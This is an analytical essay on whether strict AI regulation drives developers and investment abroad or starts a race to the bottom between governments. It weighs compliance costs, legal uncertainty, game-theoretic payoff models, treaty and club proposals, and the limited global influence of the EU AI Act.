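The Brussels effect depends on AI companies staying in the European market. Many European executives and American officials instead expect strict rules to drive business and investment to countries with lighter rules, leaving the strict region to buy AI built elsewhere. They mostly argue in terms of competitiveness, but some also argue on safety grounds that a region without leading developers has little say in how anyone builds the most capable systems.

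### Who makes the case

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave this view its most influential statement in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report requested by the European Commission's president. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He objected that many of these laws dictate how companies must work before anyone knows whether the risk is real. His example was the AI Act's extra requirements for models above a threshold of computing power, which some leading models had already crossed. He also blamed national authorities that add requirements to EU law, and limits on storing and processing data that make it harder to assemble large training sets. He concluded that, as a result, only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, and young companies may choose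 not to operate in the EU.

A year later, Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, called for a pause in the rules on high-risk systems and a radical simplification of the GDPR. He said the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20 per cent for European firms compared with American ones. He was less critical of the parts of the AI Act already in force, saying that the first bans had caused no major complications and the codes of practice had clarified companies' responsibilities.

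In a July 2025 letter, the heads of more than 40 European companies had already asked for a broader pause, a "two-year clock-stop", as Kroet (2025) reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*. The EU AI Champions Initiative organised the letter, and the signatories included Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, the chip-machine maker ASML and the French model developer Mistral. They wanted to postpone both the high-risk duties and the duties for general-purpose models, which were due within weeks although the Commission had not yet published the Code of Practice. The duties for models began on time, but the Digital Omnibus later postponed the main high-risk duties.

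American officials direct the same argument at Europe and at their own states. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He attributed America's lead to its open regulatory environment. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to work towards a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of differing state laws, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

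OpenAI (2025) had asked for something similar that March, in a submission to the White House. It counted 781 state AI bills that year and warned that such laws would let China benefit from "regulatory arbitrage". The term normally refers to a company locating where rules are weaker. OpenAI meant that Chinese developers could benefit without moving, because American states can more easily enforce their rules against American companies. Jung notes that Anthropic, by contrast, wants any federal override of state laws to be narrow.

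### Fixed costs

Some of the cost of complying with a law is much the same for a company of any size. Somebody has to read the law, work out which parts apply, write the documentation and keep it up to date. Suppose this costs 0.5 million a year:

| Yearly budget | Compliance cost | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0.5 million | 25% |
| 20 million | 0.5 million | 2.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 million | 0.05% |

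The smallest company loses a quarter of its potential product budget to regulation, while the largest loses a negligible share. This is why Vance could say that restricting AI would unfairly benefit incumbents, even though the largest companies also complain about regulation.

The assumed cost is plausible. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE, in its *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026), put dedicated compliance staff at about €100,000 a year and outside certification at more than €200,000. A company that pays for both in its first year spends at least €300,000, or 15 per cent of a €2 million budget. DIGITALEUROPE also estimated that compliance takes 10 to 20 per cent of managers' time, which may be the greater loss for a company with three managers. The association lobbies for lighter rules, so its figures are unlikely to be underestimates.

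However, the AI Act's heaviest duties for models apply only to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so they don't fall on companies in the top row of the table. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, cites a count of 12 developers that have probably trained such a model, seven of them American and one European. Draghi's report expected the next generation of models to cost as much as $1 billion each to train. Even a compliance bill of $10 million would be 1 per cent of that. The computing threshold was therefore an odd example for Draghi to choose, because it spares the young companies he was worried about.

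Fixed costs are a more serious problem in the high-risk tier, where the duties depend on what a product does. A ten-person company that sells software for screening job applicants will have the same main duties as one with 10,000 employees.

Nagrath, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, thinks the Act mainly harms American companies. They supply most of the models and many of the high-risk systems used in Europe, and the maximum fines depend on worldwide turnover from every line of business. Microsoft's turnover in its 2025 financial year was $281.7 billion, so the maximum fine of 3 per cent for breaching the model duties would be about $8.5 billion, roughly two thirds of the $13 billion a year the company expected from AI.

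Draghi and Nagrath could both be right, since American companies may pay more in total while small European ones pay more relative to their size. But only Draghi's claim explains how Europe could lose its AI industry, because a law that mostly burdened American developers would, if anything, help their European competitors.

### Legal uncertainty

It is harder for a company to budget for a law whose meaning is unsettled than for a known cost, and an investor may prefer a similar company in a country without that uncertainty. Overlap between laws makes the problem worse. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament by Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), found that each of the EU's digital laws is well targeted on its own, but that there is significant complexity where they overlap.

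Missing guidance also creates uncertainty. When the high-risk duties were still due to take effect in August 2026, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained in *Help Europe Lead in AI* that only 15 of the 45 technical standards for the Act existed. Only one member state had a working regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing products under supervision, and eight of the 27 had named the authorities that would monitor the market. Large companies have legal teams to deal with this, but the Alliance wrote that small ones must "guess at compliance and risk expensive failures, or freeze innovation".

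Legal uncertainty can burden start-ups even though they are far below the computing threshold. A start-up can lose months finding out whether its product counts as high-risk, even if it turns out not to. Uncertainty about training data affects small developers too, because the GDPR has no computing threshold. In June 2026 several start-up associations signed FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), which asks the EU to preserve a workable legal basis for training AI. In November, 16 business associations warned members of the European Parliament that overly strict data rules would leave Europe relying on foreign AI, according to the Russian agency Prime's *Europe risks losing the AI race because of its own laws* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

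But uncertainty is a reason to make rules clearer, not necessarily weaker. The Alliance said it supported the Act's high standards and wanted time to meet them. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* presents simplification as more precise regulation with clear responsibilities, not as deregulation. Delay can also create uncertainty. The Digital Omnibus came into force only six days before the high-risk deadline it postponed, so companies that had waited in the hope of a postponement could put off spending that companies preparing on time had already made.

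Countries with lenient rules can also be unpredictable. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, describes how political decisions in Washington disrupted Anthropic and made Europe's legal stability look attractive. Austria hopes this stability will bring leading AI developers to the EU, although Toma doubts that regulation can make up for Europe's lack of computing power.

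### Late launches

Rules can also delay a product's arrival. ITIF's *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), from Nagrath's think tank, cites a model that Meta withheld from the EU. Vance said some smaller firms had blocked European users altogether to avoid the GDPR.

Even short delays matter when models improve quickly. If a developer replaces its best model every six months and launches each one in Europe three months late, European companies are a version behind half the time. During those months, a start-up in Berlin that builds on the model competes with one in Boston that already has the new version.

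Late launches more clearly harm businesses that use AI than push AI development elsewhere. Meta can train a model in the same place whether or not it sells it in France. The AI Act requires no licence, so the delay comes from preparing documents and tests, and from caution about how regulators will interpret the law.

### Founders and capital

The biggest worry for a strict region is that people will start their companies elsewhere. Draghi found that founders set up 147 "unicorns", start-ups later worth more than $1 billion, in Europe between 2008 and 2021, and that 40 of these had moved their headquarters abroad, nearly all to the United States. American companies attracted 61 per cent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17 per cent and EU companies 6 per cent. The App Association, an American lobby group, predicts in *Antitrust at a Crossroads* that capital and talent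 will leave the United States too if it copies the EU's rules for digital markets.

It is less clear what a founder would gain by leaving. The AI Act applies to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, so a company that moves from Paris to San Francisco has the same duties towards its French customers as before. It could avoid those duties by giving up the customers, but it could do that without moving.

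This objection is strong but incomplete. A new company usually sells at home first, so an American start-up can grow for years before it deals with European law, while a European one has to comply from its first sale or begin in a foreign market. Under the GDPR, a company established in the EU must also protect the data of people wherever they live, while a company with no EU establishment generally has to apply the law only to people in the EU. Moving out of the EU can therefore reduce a company's obligations under privacy law, even though it makes little difference under the AI Act.

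The timing also suggests that the AI Act is not the main cause of Europe's weakness. In 2024 American developers produced 40 large foundation models (the general-purpose models on which others build), Chinese developers 15 and EU developers three, according to figures in Draghi's speech. The Act's duties for models did not apply until August 2025. Expectations of the law may have deterred some investors before then, and the GDPR had applied since 2018, but the companies that dominate AI were already mostly American.

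Draghi presents regulation as only part of the explanation. His report traces Europe's position in digital technology to an industrial structure that has hardly changed in 20 years, and he thinks European start-ups raise less venture capital partly because the EU's fragmented market gives them less room to grow. In his 2025 speech he said that industrial electricity prices in Europe were more than double those in America, and that power made up as much as 40 per cent of a data centre's operating costs. Halving the price of power would then cut those costs by up to a fifth, which is far more than a large developer spends on legal work. OpenAI, in an October 2025 submission, agreed that America's lead depends on chips, data, talent and energy.

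These totals cannot separate the effect of regulation from other causes. That requires studies that compare similar companies with and without a rule. The think tank Bruegel, in *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union’s digital deregulation push* (2025), criticised the Commission for reducing the burden of its digital rules without rigorously analysing the expected effects.

### The argument that lost leadership means lost safety

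If strict rules do push development elsewhere, they could make AI more dangerous. Developers in countries with strict rules would fall behind, and others would build the most capable systems under weaker rules or for a hostile government. The stricter countries would still be exposed, because a cyberattack or an engineered virus can cross borders, but they would have lost much of their influence over the developers.

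OpenAI's March 2025 submission applies this argument to the United States and China. The company warned that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to manipulate its models to cause harm, and said that those models more readily explained how to commit crimes such as identity fraud. OpenAI had an obvious interest, since it asked in the same document for relief from state laws on the safety of frontier models. But it also proposed a voluntary federal scheme for evaluating models, so it wasn't arguing against all oversight. Vance went further in Paris, saying that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025).

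Whether the argument works depends on how long the lead is and how much the rules delay developers. A three-month delay would put a rival ahead if American developers lead by two months, but not if they lead by ten. OpenAI said the lead was narrow and shrinking, but it didn't estimate how long any state law would delay developers. Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents, as California requires, mostly take staff time. A law that made developers wait for a licence could delay them much more.

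"Weaker rules" also doesn't accurately describe China's checks before launch, although checks on content offer limited reassurance about weapons or loss of control. The stronger concern is what the Chinese government might do with the most capable systems, and even excellent safety laws would not remove that concern.

In Europe the worry is mainly about influence. After the Commission's president said that Europe should shape the AI race, sceptical members of the European Parliament replied that most leading developers are based elsewhere, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). They have a point, but a government can have power over a developer it doesn't host. The AI Office can demand access to an American company's model and fine the company because it wants European customers. The Office has much less power over Chinese developers, whose chatbots account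 for 0.03 per cent of European chatbot traffic, according to figures Nagrath cites.

A regulator whose power over developers comes from controlling sales has the least power before a model is sold, while the developer is still testing it or using it only in-house. California can require reports on in-house models because the developers are based there. A region with no strong developers of its own also has more to lose if a foreign developer withdraws its product, so its regulators may hesitate to use their powers.

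The argument therefore matters most for California, which has the developers and could lose them. Europe had few to lose when the Act's duties for models began. Repealing those duties would weaken Europe's hold over American developers, and Europe would still have expensive electricity and a fragmented market.

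## The view that divergence starts a race to the bottom

Strict rules can erode even if no company moves abroad. A government that expects to lose AI developers may loosen its rules, which makes other governments look strict by comparison and gives them a reason to loosen theirs too. In this race to the bottom, every government may end up with weaker rules than it wanted and no advantage over the others.

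The race-to-the-bottom theory holds that governments loosen rules to compete with one another. A list of loosened laws doesn't establish this, since a government may repeal a rule because it was a bad one.

A race between companies is a separate problem from a race between governments. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model companies that choose when to deploy a new AI system, and find that they deploy too early when the first to market gains a large advantage. Companies can also deploy too late, since they may wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. A government can in principle stop companies from rushing by making them all wait, but no authority can do the same to governments, which is why people who hold this view are interested in treaties and trade measures.

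### How governments and companies play against each other

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) describe in detail how governments and companies respond to each other. They call their account a model, though it is a sequence of moves with no equations.

In the simplest version, a single government starts with a rule about conduct on its own territory, because that kind is easiest to enforce. A company can comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the activity to a country with weaker rules while still selling to the same customers. The government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

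Regulation is easy to evade with digital products, which don't have to pass through a port. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair use exception to copyright. Europeans could use the service, but EU copyright law didn't apply to the scanning. AI developers may have a similar option. The AI Act requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unsettled whether that law covers training outside the EU. This gives them a reason to train elsewhere.

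Arbitrage sometimes leads to more regulation rather than a race to the bottom, because governments respond to evasion with laws that reach further. After an American court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give emails stored in Europe to the FBI, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which makes American companies hand over data wherever they keep it. Competition authorities in the United States and the EU likewise began to prosecute cartels formed abroad if they raised prices at home.

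The race becomes possible once several governments compete. A company that saves money by moving can share some of the gain with its new host through jobs, exports and tax revenue, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules weak. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore much of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with similar incentives. In a summary for the website ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold go further and say that, to prevent enforcement of the GDPR, technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator, meaning that it came to serve their interests.

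Governments therefore face a trade-off. If their laws stop at the border, companies can engage in arbitrage. If every government extends its laws abroad, companies can't escape by moving, but they face overlapping and sometimes contradictory duties. They then have to pay for more legal work and build regional versions, and they lose the savings of selling one product everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues describe four ways this can end:

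| Outcome | When it is likely | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Adapting the product is cheap, and governments tolerate some arbitrage | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Separate rules are costly, and governments want similar things | Competition authorities' cooperation on mergers |
| Brussels effect | Companies want one product, and other governments don't object | USB-C sockets on iPhones |
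| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google and Meta leaving China |

They expect AI regulation to fragment, with occasional brief periods of cooperation. Governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and are reluctant to let a foreign power write the rules. They can also use their control of chips and data against each other. The United States has worked with the EU to limit China's access to advanced chips, and China restricts who can use certain data about its citizens. Some countries may accept worse models at home if this puts them further ahead of their rivals.

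Isolation is difficult, however, because training a capable model takes a great deal of data and computing power. Like-minded countries could therefore form clubs with common rules. The United States and Europe might harmonise some of their rules, which would also make isolation harder for China. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that harmonisation will go much further unless governments come to see AI as a threat to humanity comparable to nuclear weapons.

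This account presents a race to the bottom as a risk, not as its main prediction. It cites pressure on privacy and safety laws as an early sign of one, including technology companies' successful campaign to get California's governor to veto an AI bill in 2024. But the same governor signed SB 53 a year later, so that example now looks less like the start of a race.

Their forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because almost any future will contain some fragmentation and some cooperation. Fragmentation is close to the opposite of a race to the bottom, in which governments converge on weak rules because they fear losing companies. A government that keeps its own rules even when companies leave is not taking part in such a race.

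### Deregulating to win

The argument for loosening rules is often more about security than business. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that moving a month faster does more for national security than any oversight could by reducing risk, so a country should win first and regulate later. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that this belief depends on three wrong assumptions: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows developers substantially, and that winning makes a country safer.

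Abiri argues against the idea of a lasting lead by citing Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much computing capacity for AI and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. His explanation is that knowledge spreads quickly through open models, researchers who change jobs, and cheaper methods of training.

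These figures are nearly two years old, and in late 2026 the best Chinese open models are still some months behind the leading American ones. A lead of months supports his point that leads are short, but it also supports his opponents' view, because a government that mainly fears being second has more reason to loosen its rules when the race is close.

Abiri's evidence on whether regulation slows developers comes mostly from other industries. In Britain, a regulatory sandbox for financial start-ups cut authorisation time by 40 per cent. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress modernised the process. He concedes that bad regulation can be a serious burden, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law passed after the financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

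This evidence shows that well-run regulators are faster than badly run ones, but not that regulated developers move as fast as unregulated ones, which is the comparison that matters in a race. The stronger reply to the deregulators is that many AI rules, such as California's, probably delay a large developer very little.

Abiri's argument about security follows from his argument about leads. If rivals obtain a capability within months, a country that developed it without safeguards has given them a dangerous tool and kept the advantage only briefly. He applies this to disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, then to biological weapons, and eventually to systems that nobody can control. His reasoning is persuasive for stolen or openly released models, but weaker where foreign developers build the capability themselves, since American rules don't bind them. Abiri accepts that countries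 acting alone are unlikely to contain these risks.

He also disputes the premise that China regulates lightly. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed a security assessment. American companies that ask for relief by claiming their Chinese competitors have no rules are wrong.

However, some of Abiri's other evidence suggests that China adjusts its rules to avoid slowing its developers. The final version of the 2023 rules dropped a licensing requirement that the draft had applied to every service. Later models often cleared the process within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The legal scholar Angela Zhang, whom Abiri cites, thinks lenient regulation may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. China's government keeps its deliberations private, so outsiders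 can't tell how far fear of the United States explains these choices.

### A two-region game

A simple game shows why governments might loosen rules that they would all prefer to keep. Two regions each choose strict or lax rules. Each pair of illustrative numbers in the table gives region A's payoff and then region B's, counting both business and safety.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
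| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 4 by loosening and 3 by staying strict. If B is lax, A gets 2 by loosening and 1 by staying strict. A therefore loosens regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 2 each, although both would have had 3 by staying strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a strict region admits only products that meet its rules, wherever the developer is based. Developers in a lax region then have to comply or lose their customers in the strict one, so lax rules attract less business. The strict region's own developers also no longer face unregulated competition at home.

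| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 2.2, 2.5 |
| **A is lax** | 2.5, 2.2 | 2, 2 |

Strictness is now the better choice in both cases (3 against 2.5, and 2.2 against 2), so neither region has to trust the other.

Both changes in the payoffs are necessary. If the strict region shut out so many useful products that it got only 1.5 instead of 2.2, a region would do better by being strict only when the other region was strict too. Either both regions would be strict or both would be lax, depending on what each expected the other to do.

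The AI Act already sets conditions of this kind for models sold in the EU. It regulates much less of what a developer does before a sale, so for training and in-house use, governments face a situation closer to the one in the first table.

### What the game leaves out

**Unequal markets.** In the second table, the strict region's access rule lowers the lone lax region's payoff by 1.5, from 4 to 2.5. If that loss is proportional to the size of the strict region's market, halving the market cuts the loss to 0.75. The lax region then gets 3.25, which makes loosening worthwhile again. With these numbers, a region can deter another from loosening only if its market is at least two thirds of the assumed size. The deterrent effect depends on how much the other region's developers sell in that market. Losing the European market would hurt a developer with many paying customers there much more than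 one that earns nearly all its revenue at home.

**Security rivalry.** Market access can stop a race for business without stopping a race for power, because a government may care about being ahead of its rival as well as about its own payoff. If it cares only about being ahead, its score is its own payoff minus its rival's. In the second table, two strict regions then score 0 each, while a region that loosens alone scores 0.3, so both loosen despite the access rule. The same happens if a government minds a rival's gain more than five eighths as much as it values an equal gain of its own.

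**Accidents that cross borders.** Suppose that, in the first table, each lax region also causes an expected harm of 0.8 to both regions. A region still gains by loosening alone, getting 3.2 instead of 3, but if both loosen, each gets only 0.4. If the harm is above 1, each region does better by being strict, whatever the other does. Moderate shared dangers therefore make the race more damaging without ending it, and only severe ones give governments a selfish reason to stop.

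Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using a much more detailed model. Two states each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that harms both, and pausing slows a state down. The model also includes how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build such a system.

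If both states think a catastrophe would be harmful enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they think it would be less harmful and they are almost equally advanced, both race. Between these cases, both may prefer a joint pause but fear pausing alone, or the leader may pause while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. Pausing is more attractive if the winner gains less, or if there is some uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

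The researchers chose the 15 per cent figure based on surveys of experts, and a complete pause is far more drastic than the laws now in force. Still, the model shows what governments would have to believe for racing to be rational. OpenAI claims that America's lead is narrow and shrinking. In the model, both states race under those conditions unless they also take the danger very seriously.

The two-region game assumes that a strict region enforces its rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators, and finds that a regulator always does better by not enforcing if nobody rewards good work or notices bad work. Enforcement costs money, and in the model the regulator's income depends on how many people use AI, not on how safe it is. Heavier punishments for developers don't help, because the regulator still has no reason to impose them.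 It can help if the government rewards regulators who catch unsafe developers, or if users stop trusting AI where the regulator has a bad reputation. A government under competitive pressure could therefore keep a strict law but stop enforcing it, which is harder for other governments to detect than a repeal.

Few formal models directly address rivalry between regulators. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which studies how language models behave in a regulation game, acknowledges that it leaves out company relocation and competition between regulators. Abiri cites a 2024 model by Chan, Papyshev and Yarime that covers the United States, the EU, Britain, Russia and China. In that model, minimal regulation was never best for consumers, and strict regulation became best when foreign competition was strong. A government that cares more about its developers than its consumers might still choose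 differently.

### Why the proposed remedies differ

People who expect a race to the bottom disagree about how to prevent it, largely because they have different payoffs in mind.

Those who think the temptation to cheat is strong tend to want a treaty with penalties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that members restrict frontier research and check on each other through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers. Members would also deny AI chips to countries outside the agreement, and could use sanctions if that failed. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues for a lighter treaty, on the grounds that no rational state would want to build superintelligence if it had even limited confidence that others weren't building it. The problem would then be a lack of trust between states, and checking would matter more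 than punishment.

A leading state may not want to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calculates that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race could still gain from joining, under plausible assumptions about the prize and the risk of catastrophe. If the leader was still reluctant, the laggard could offer concessions. But these proposals mostly concern the most extreme systems, and governments could sign all of them and still compete to weaken their rules on hiring software or incident reports.

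Clubs appeal to those who think a global agreement is out of reach. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Trager and others for an international body that would certify states. To stay certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies make access to their markets depend on verifiable safety standards. It predicts that limits on chip exports will become less effective as developers learn to do more with less computing power. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) argues that countries with no frontier developers could also jointly set standards for the models they import. Such a club solves the problem of unequal markets, because several small countries together may be a market that developers can't afford to lose.

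A jurisdiction with a large market can also set rules for access to it without anyone else's consent, as the EU does. This is a considerable advantage when the United States and China are unwilling to accept binding limits. But the jurisdiction has little influence over developers that don't need its customers.

Lancieri and colleagues mention mutual recognition, under which each government accepts the other's approval of a product, as one route to harmonisation. It may appeal to those who think companies lobby for weaker rules mainly because they have to comply with several sets of them. But it could also make the race to the bottom worse, since a company could seek approval from whichever government was easiest to satisfy, much as technology companies settled in Ireland. To prevent this, the governments would need a common minimum standard and some way to check that the others enforce it.

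All four remedies assume that governments want strict rules but are afraid to be the only ones with them. If companies have captured the governments, cooperation may not help. In their ProMarket summary, Lancieri and colleagues say the greatest risk is that governments will harmonise on the companies' terms, agreeing on weak rules because the industry prefers them. A club could then leave some members with weaker rules than they had before joining.

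## The view that regional influence is limited and variety is useful

Treaties, clubs and the Brussels effect would all make AI rules more alike. Some researchers doubt this will happen, because no region has enough influence to set the rules for everyone. Others think variety is useful, since nobody yet knows which rules work and governments can learn more by trying different ones. These claims need separate evidence, because regional influence could be limited even if variety were harmful.

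### Limits on any one region's influence

In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, the legal scholar Almada (2025) notes that the EU can also spread its approach by training other countries' regulators. But he expects the AI Act to have less influence abroad than the GDPR, because of what he calls friction and active resistance.

Friction covers unintended obstacles. Many countries lack the legal and technical experts to apply rules on high-risk systems or general-purpose models, so they couldn't copy the Act. The Act is also hard to copy because it combines product-safety audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute. According to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, even EU lawyers struggle to parse it. Resistance is deliberate. Companies that find the Act burdensome may lobby against similar laws elsewhere, and governments that want "digital sovereignty"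 may avoid the EU's approach on principle.

Alex Engler made a more detailed forecast in *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, which Brookings published in 2022 while the Act was still a draft. He expected the clearest Brussels effect for AI inside products such as medical devices and industrial machinery, because a manufacturer saves money by running one production line that meets one standard. But he didn't think the EU would write that standard alone. European standards bodies work closely with international ones, which gives foreign exporters and governments a way to influence the details.

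For AI used in services such as hiring, Engler expected the effect to depend on how the product works. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from a worldwide network of users, so changing them only for Europe would be difficult. A company that builds a separate hiring model for each client and language could easily follow the Act in Europe alone. It might keep activity logs everywhere, since logging costs little once the software exists, but skip expensive human oversight outside the EU.

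He also thought most websites would tell all visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, but that phone apps might not, because they often have national versions. Siegmann and Anderljung expected only a weak effect here. The disagreement is understandable. Showing the notice everywhere and showing it only in Europe both cost almost nothing, so small differences in habit or taste could decide which a company chooses.

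Engler concluded that the EU had good reasons to regulate AI, but that setting a global standard might not be one of them. European officials had argued that EU companies would benefit from adapting first, which is true only if other countries adopt the same rules later. His forecast doesn't cover the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which are the part that matters most for catastrophic risk. His reasoning about LinkedIn suggests that these rules would have more influence abroad, since a developer usually offers all its customers the same model.

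### Experimentalist governance

The case for variety draws on the theory of experimentalist governance, in which regulators who are unsure what works try different rules, watch one another and copy what succeeds. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define it as a cycle. Central and local bodies first agree on provisional goals and ways to measure progress. The local bodies then pursue the goals in their own way, but in return they must report their results and let their peers compare them with those of other methods. Finally, everyone revises the goals and procedures based on the comparison.

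Their example from data privacy shows how influence can run in both directions. The EU required foreign companies to follow its privacy rules to gain access to its market. The United States negotiated an arrangement in which American companies doing business in Europe followed a version of those rules, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC interpreted its new role broadly, and some American states began to require companies to disclose data breaches. Large American companies responded by building privacy into their general risk management, and their methods then informed the European debate about revising EU privacy law.

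Crum (2025), a political scientist in Amsterdam, argues in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that this theory fits AI better than the Brussels effect does. He gives three reasons why AI differs from earlier digital technology.

His most convincing reason is that nobody can reliably estimate the risks of AI, which range from mass unemployment to systems that pursue purposes of their own. Laws on privacy or online hate speech, by contrast, dealt with problems that existed before the internet, so lawmakers had older rules to build on. The uncertainty about AI affects every government.

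Crum also thinks AI companies have more to gain from regulation than internet companies did, because they can't persuade the public to trust their products on their own. That may be true of a firm selling medical software to hospitals, but it is less obviously true of frontier developers, since OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws.

His third reason is that the market for AI will probably be less concentrated. A social network is valuable because other people use it, whereas a customer can replace one AI model with another fairly easily. Companies can also adapt AI applications to each country, which weakens the Brussels effect. Crum is probably right about applications. But Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, point out that only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and that smaller firms build products on them. A firm that rents its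 model can't easily make a separate European version of it.

Crum supports his argument with a close reading of the AI Act, which he considers procedural and open-ended. The Act contains some concrete rules, such as the list of banned uses and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. But it mostly requires companies to assess their own risks and to document and justify their decisions, while standards bodies and codes of practice supply the details. Regulators impose fines only after a long exchange with the company. The Act also contains two competing strategies, national supervision for most high-risk systems and central supervision for general-purpose models. Crum thinks one may eventually dominate. He doubts that other countries will treat such an unfinished law as a gold standard.

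The Digital Omnibus has since confirmed that the Act can be revised. It is weaker evidence of learning, because the EU postponed the main high-risk duties before they had applied to anyone. In Sabel and Zeitlin's cycle, revision follows a review of what happened, but here there were no results to compare, only predictions about costs and complaints about missing standards.

### The weaknesses that would spread with the AI Act

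Almada and Radu expect the Act to have only a limited Brussels effect, but they worry about the influence it will have. In their view, the Act uses a template from product safety law to protect fundamental rights and does so badly. Any country or company that adopted the template would adopt its faults too.

The EU chose the template partly for legal reasons. It can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and protecting fundamental rights isn't a sufficient basis for a law. The Commission therefore relied on the EU's general power to harmonise rules for the single market, and on methods it already used for product safety.

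Product safety law treats risk as the likelihood of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. This works well enough for a lift cable that might snap, but poorly for harms that are slight in each case and add up. For example, a screening tool might be somewhat too likely to reject older applicants. One wrongful rejection is a minor harm, but an applicant who meets the same tool at every employer may not find a job at all. This cumulative harm would not show up if each rejection were assessed on its own.

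Almada and Radu also object to who interprets the rules. The high-risk requirements are abstract, so the company that makes a system must turn them into software, often with the help of technical standards. Private bodies write those standards in technical language, with little public involvement, even when they concern people's rights.

These faults could spread through the market if buyers abroad took compliance with the Act as proof that a product respects rights. They could also spread through legislation, because although most parliaments have the power to protect rights directly, a country with few AI experts may prefer to copy the EU's work. (Almada's later point about friction is that such a country may be unable to copy it. Both seem possible.) The EU also tried to bring a separate AI treaty closer to the Act while the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member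 states, was drafting it. The treaty might otherwise have made up for some of the Act's gaps.

This criticism applies more to hiring or policing software than to frontier models. A cyberattack or an engineered virus causes physical or financial harm, which product safety law was designed for. The formula is still hard to apply to these harms, because nobody knows how likely they are.

### What learning from variety requires

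Regulators can learn from different rules only if they can compare the results. The main example in *Global Experimentalist Governance* (De Burca, Keohane and Sabel, 2014) is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty in force since 1989. Its members agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and to reassess their controls every four years. Committees of regulators and industrial users looked for substitutes and could allow exemptions for essential uses. Developing countries wrote their own plans for each industry. The members also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Countries could vary the means, but they shared a binding goal and a way of measuring progress.

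AI regulators have much less in common. Their laws define the relevant risks differently, so a place with a wider definition could report more incidents even if its AI is no more dangerous.

Comparing regions is even harder when companies sell the same model everywhere, because a strict rule in one region can affect the others. If a developer improves its testing to satisfy the EU and releases the resulting model worldwide, users in Texas benefit as much as users in France. An observer who sees the same outcomes in both places might wrongly conclude that the European rule achieved nothing.

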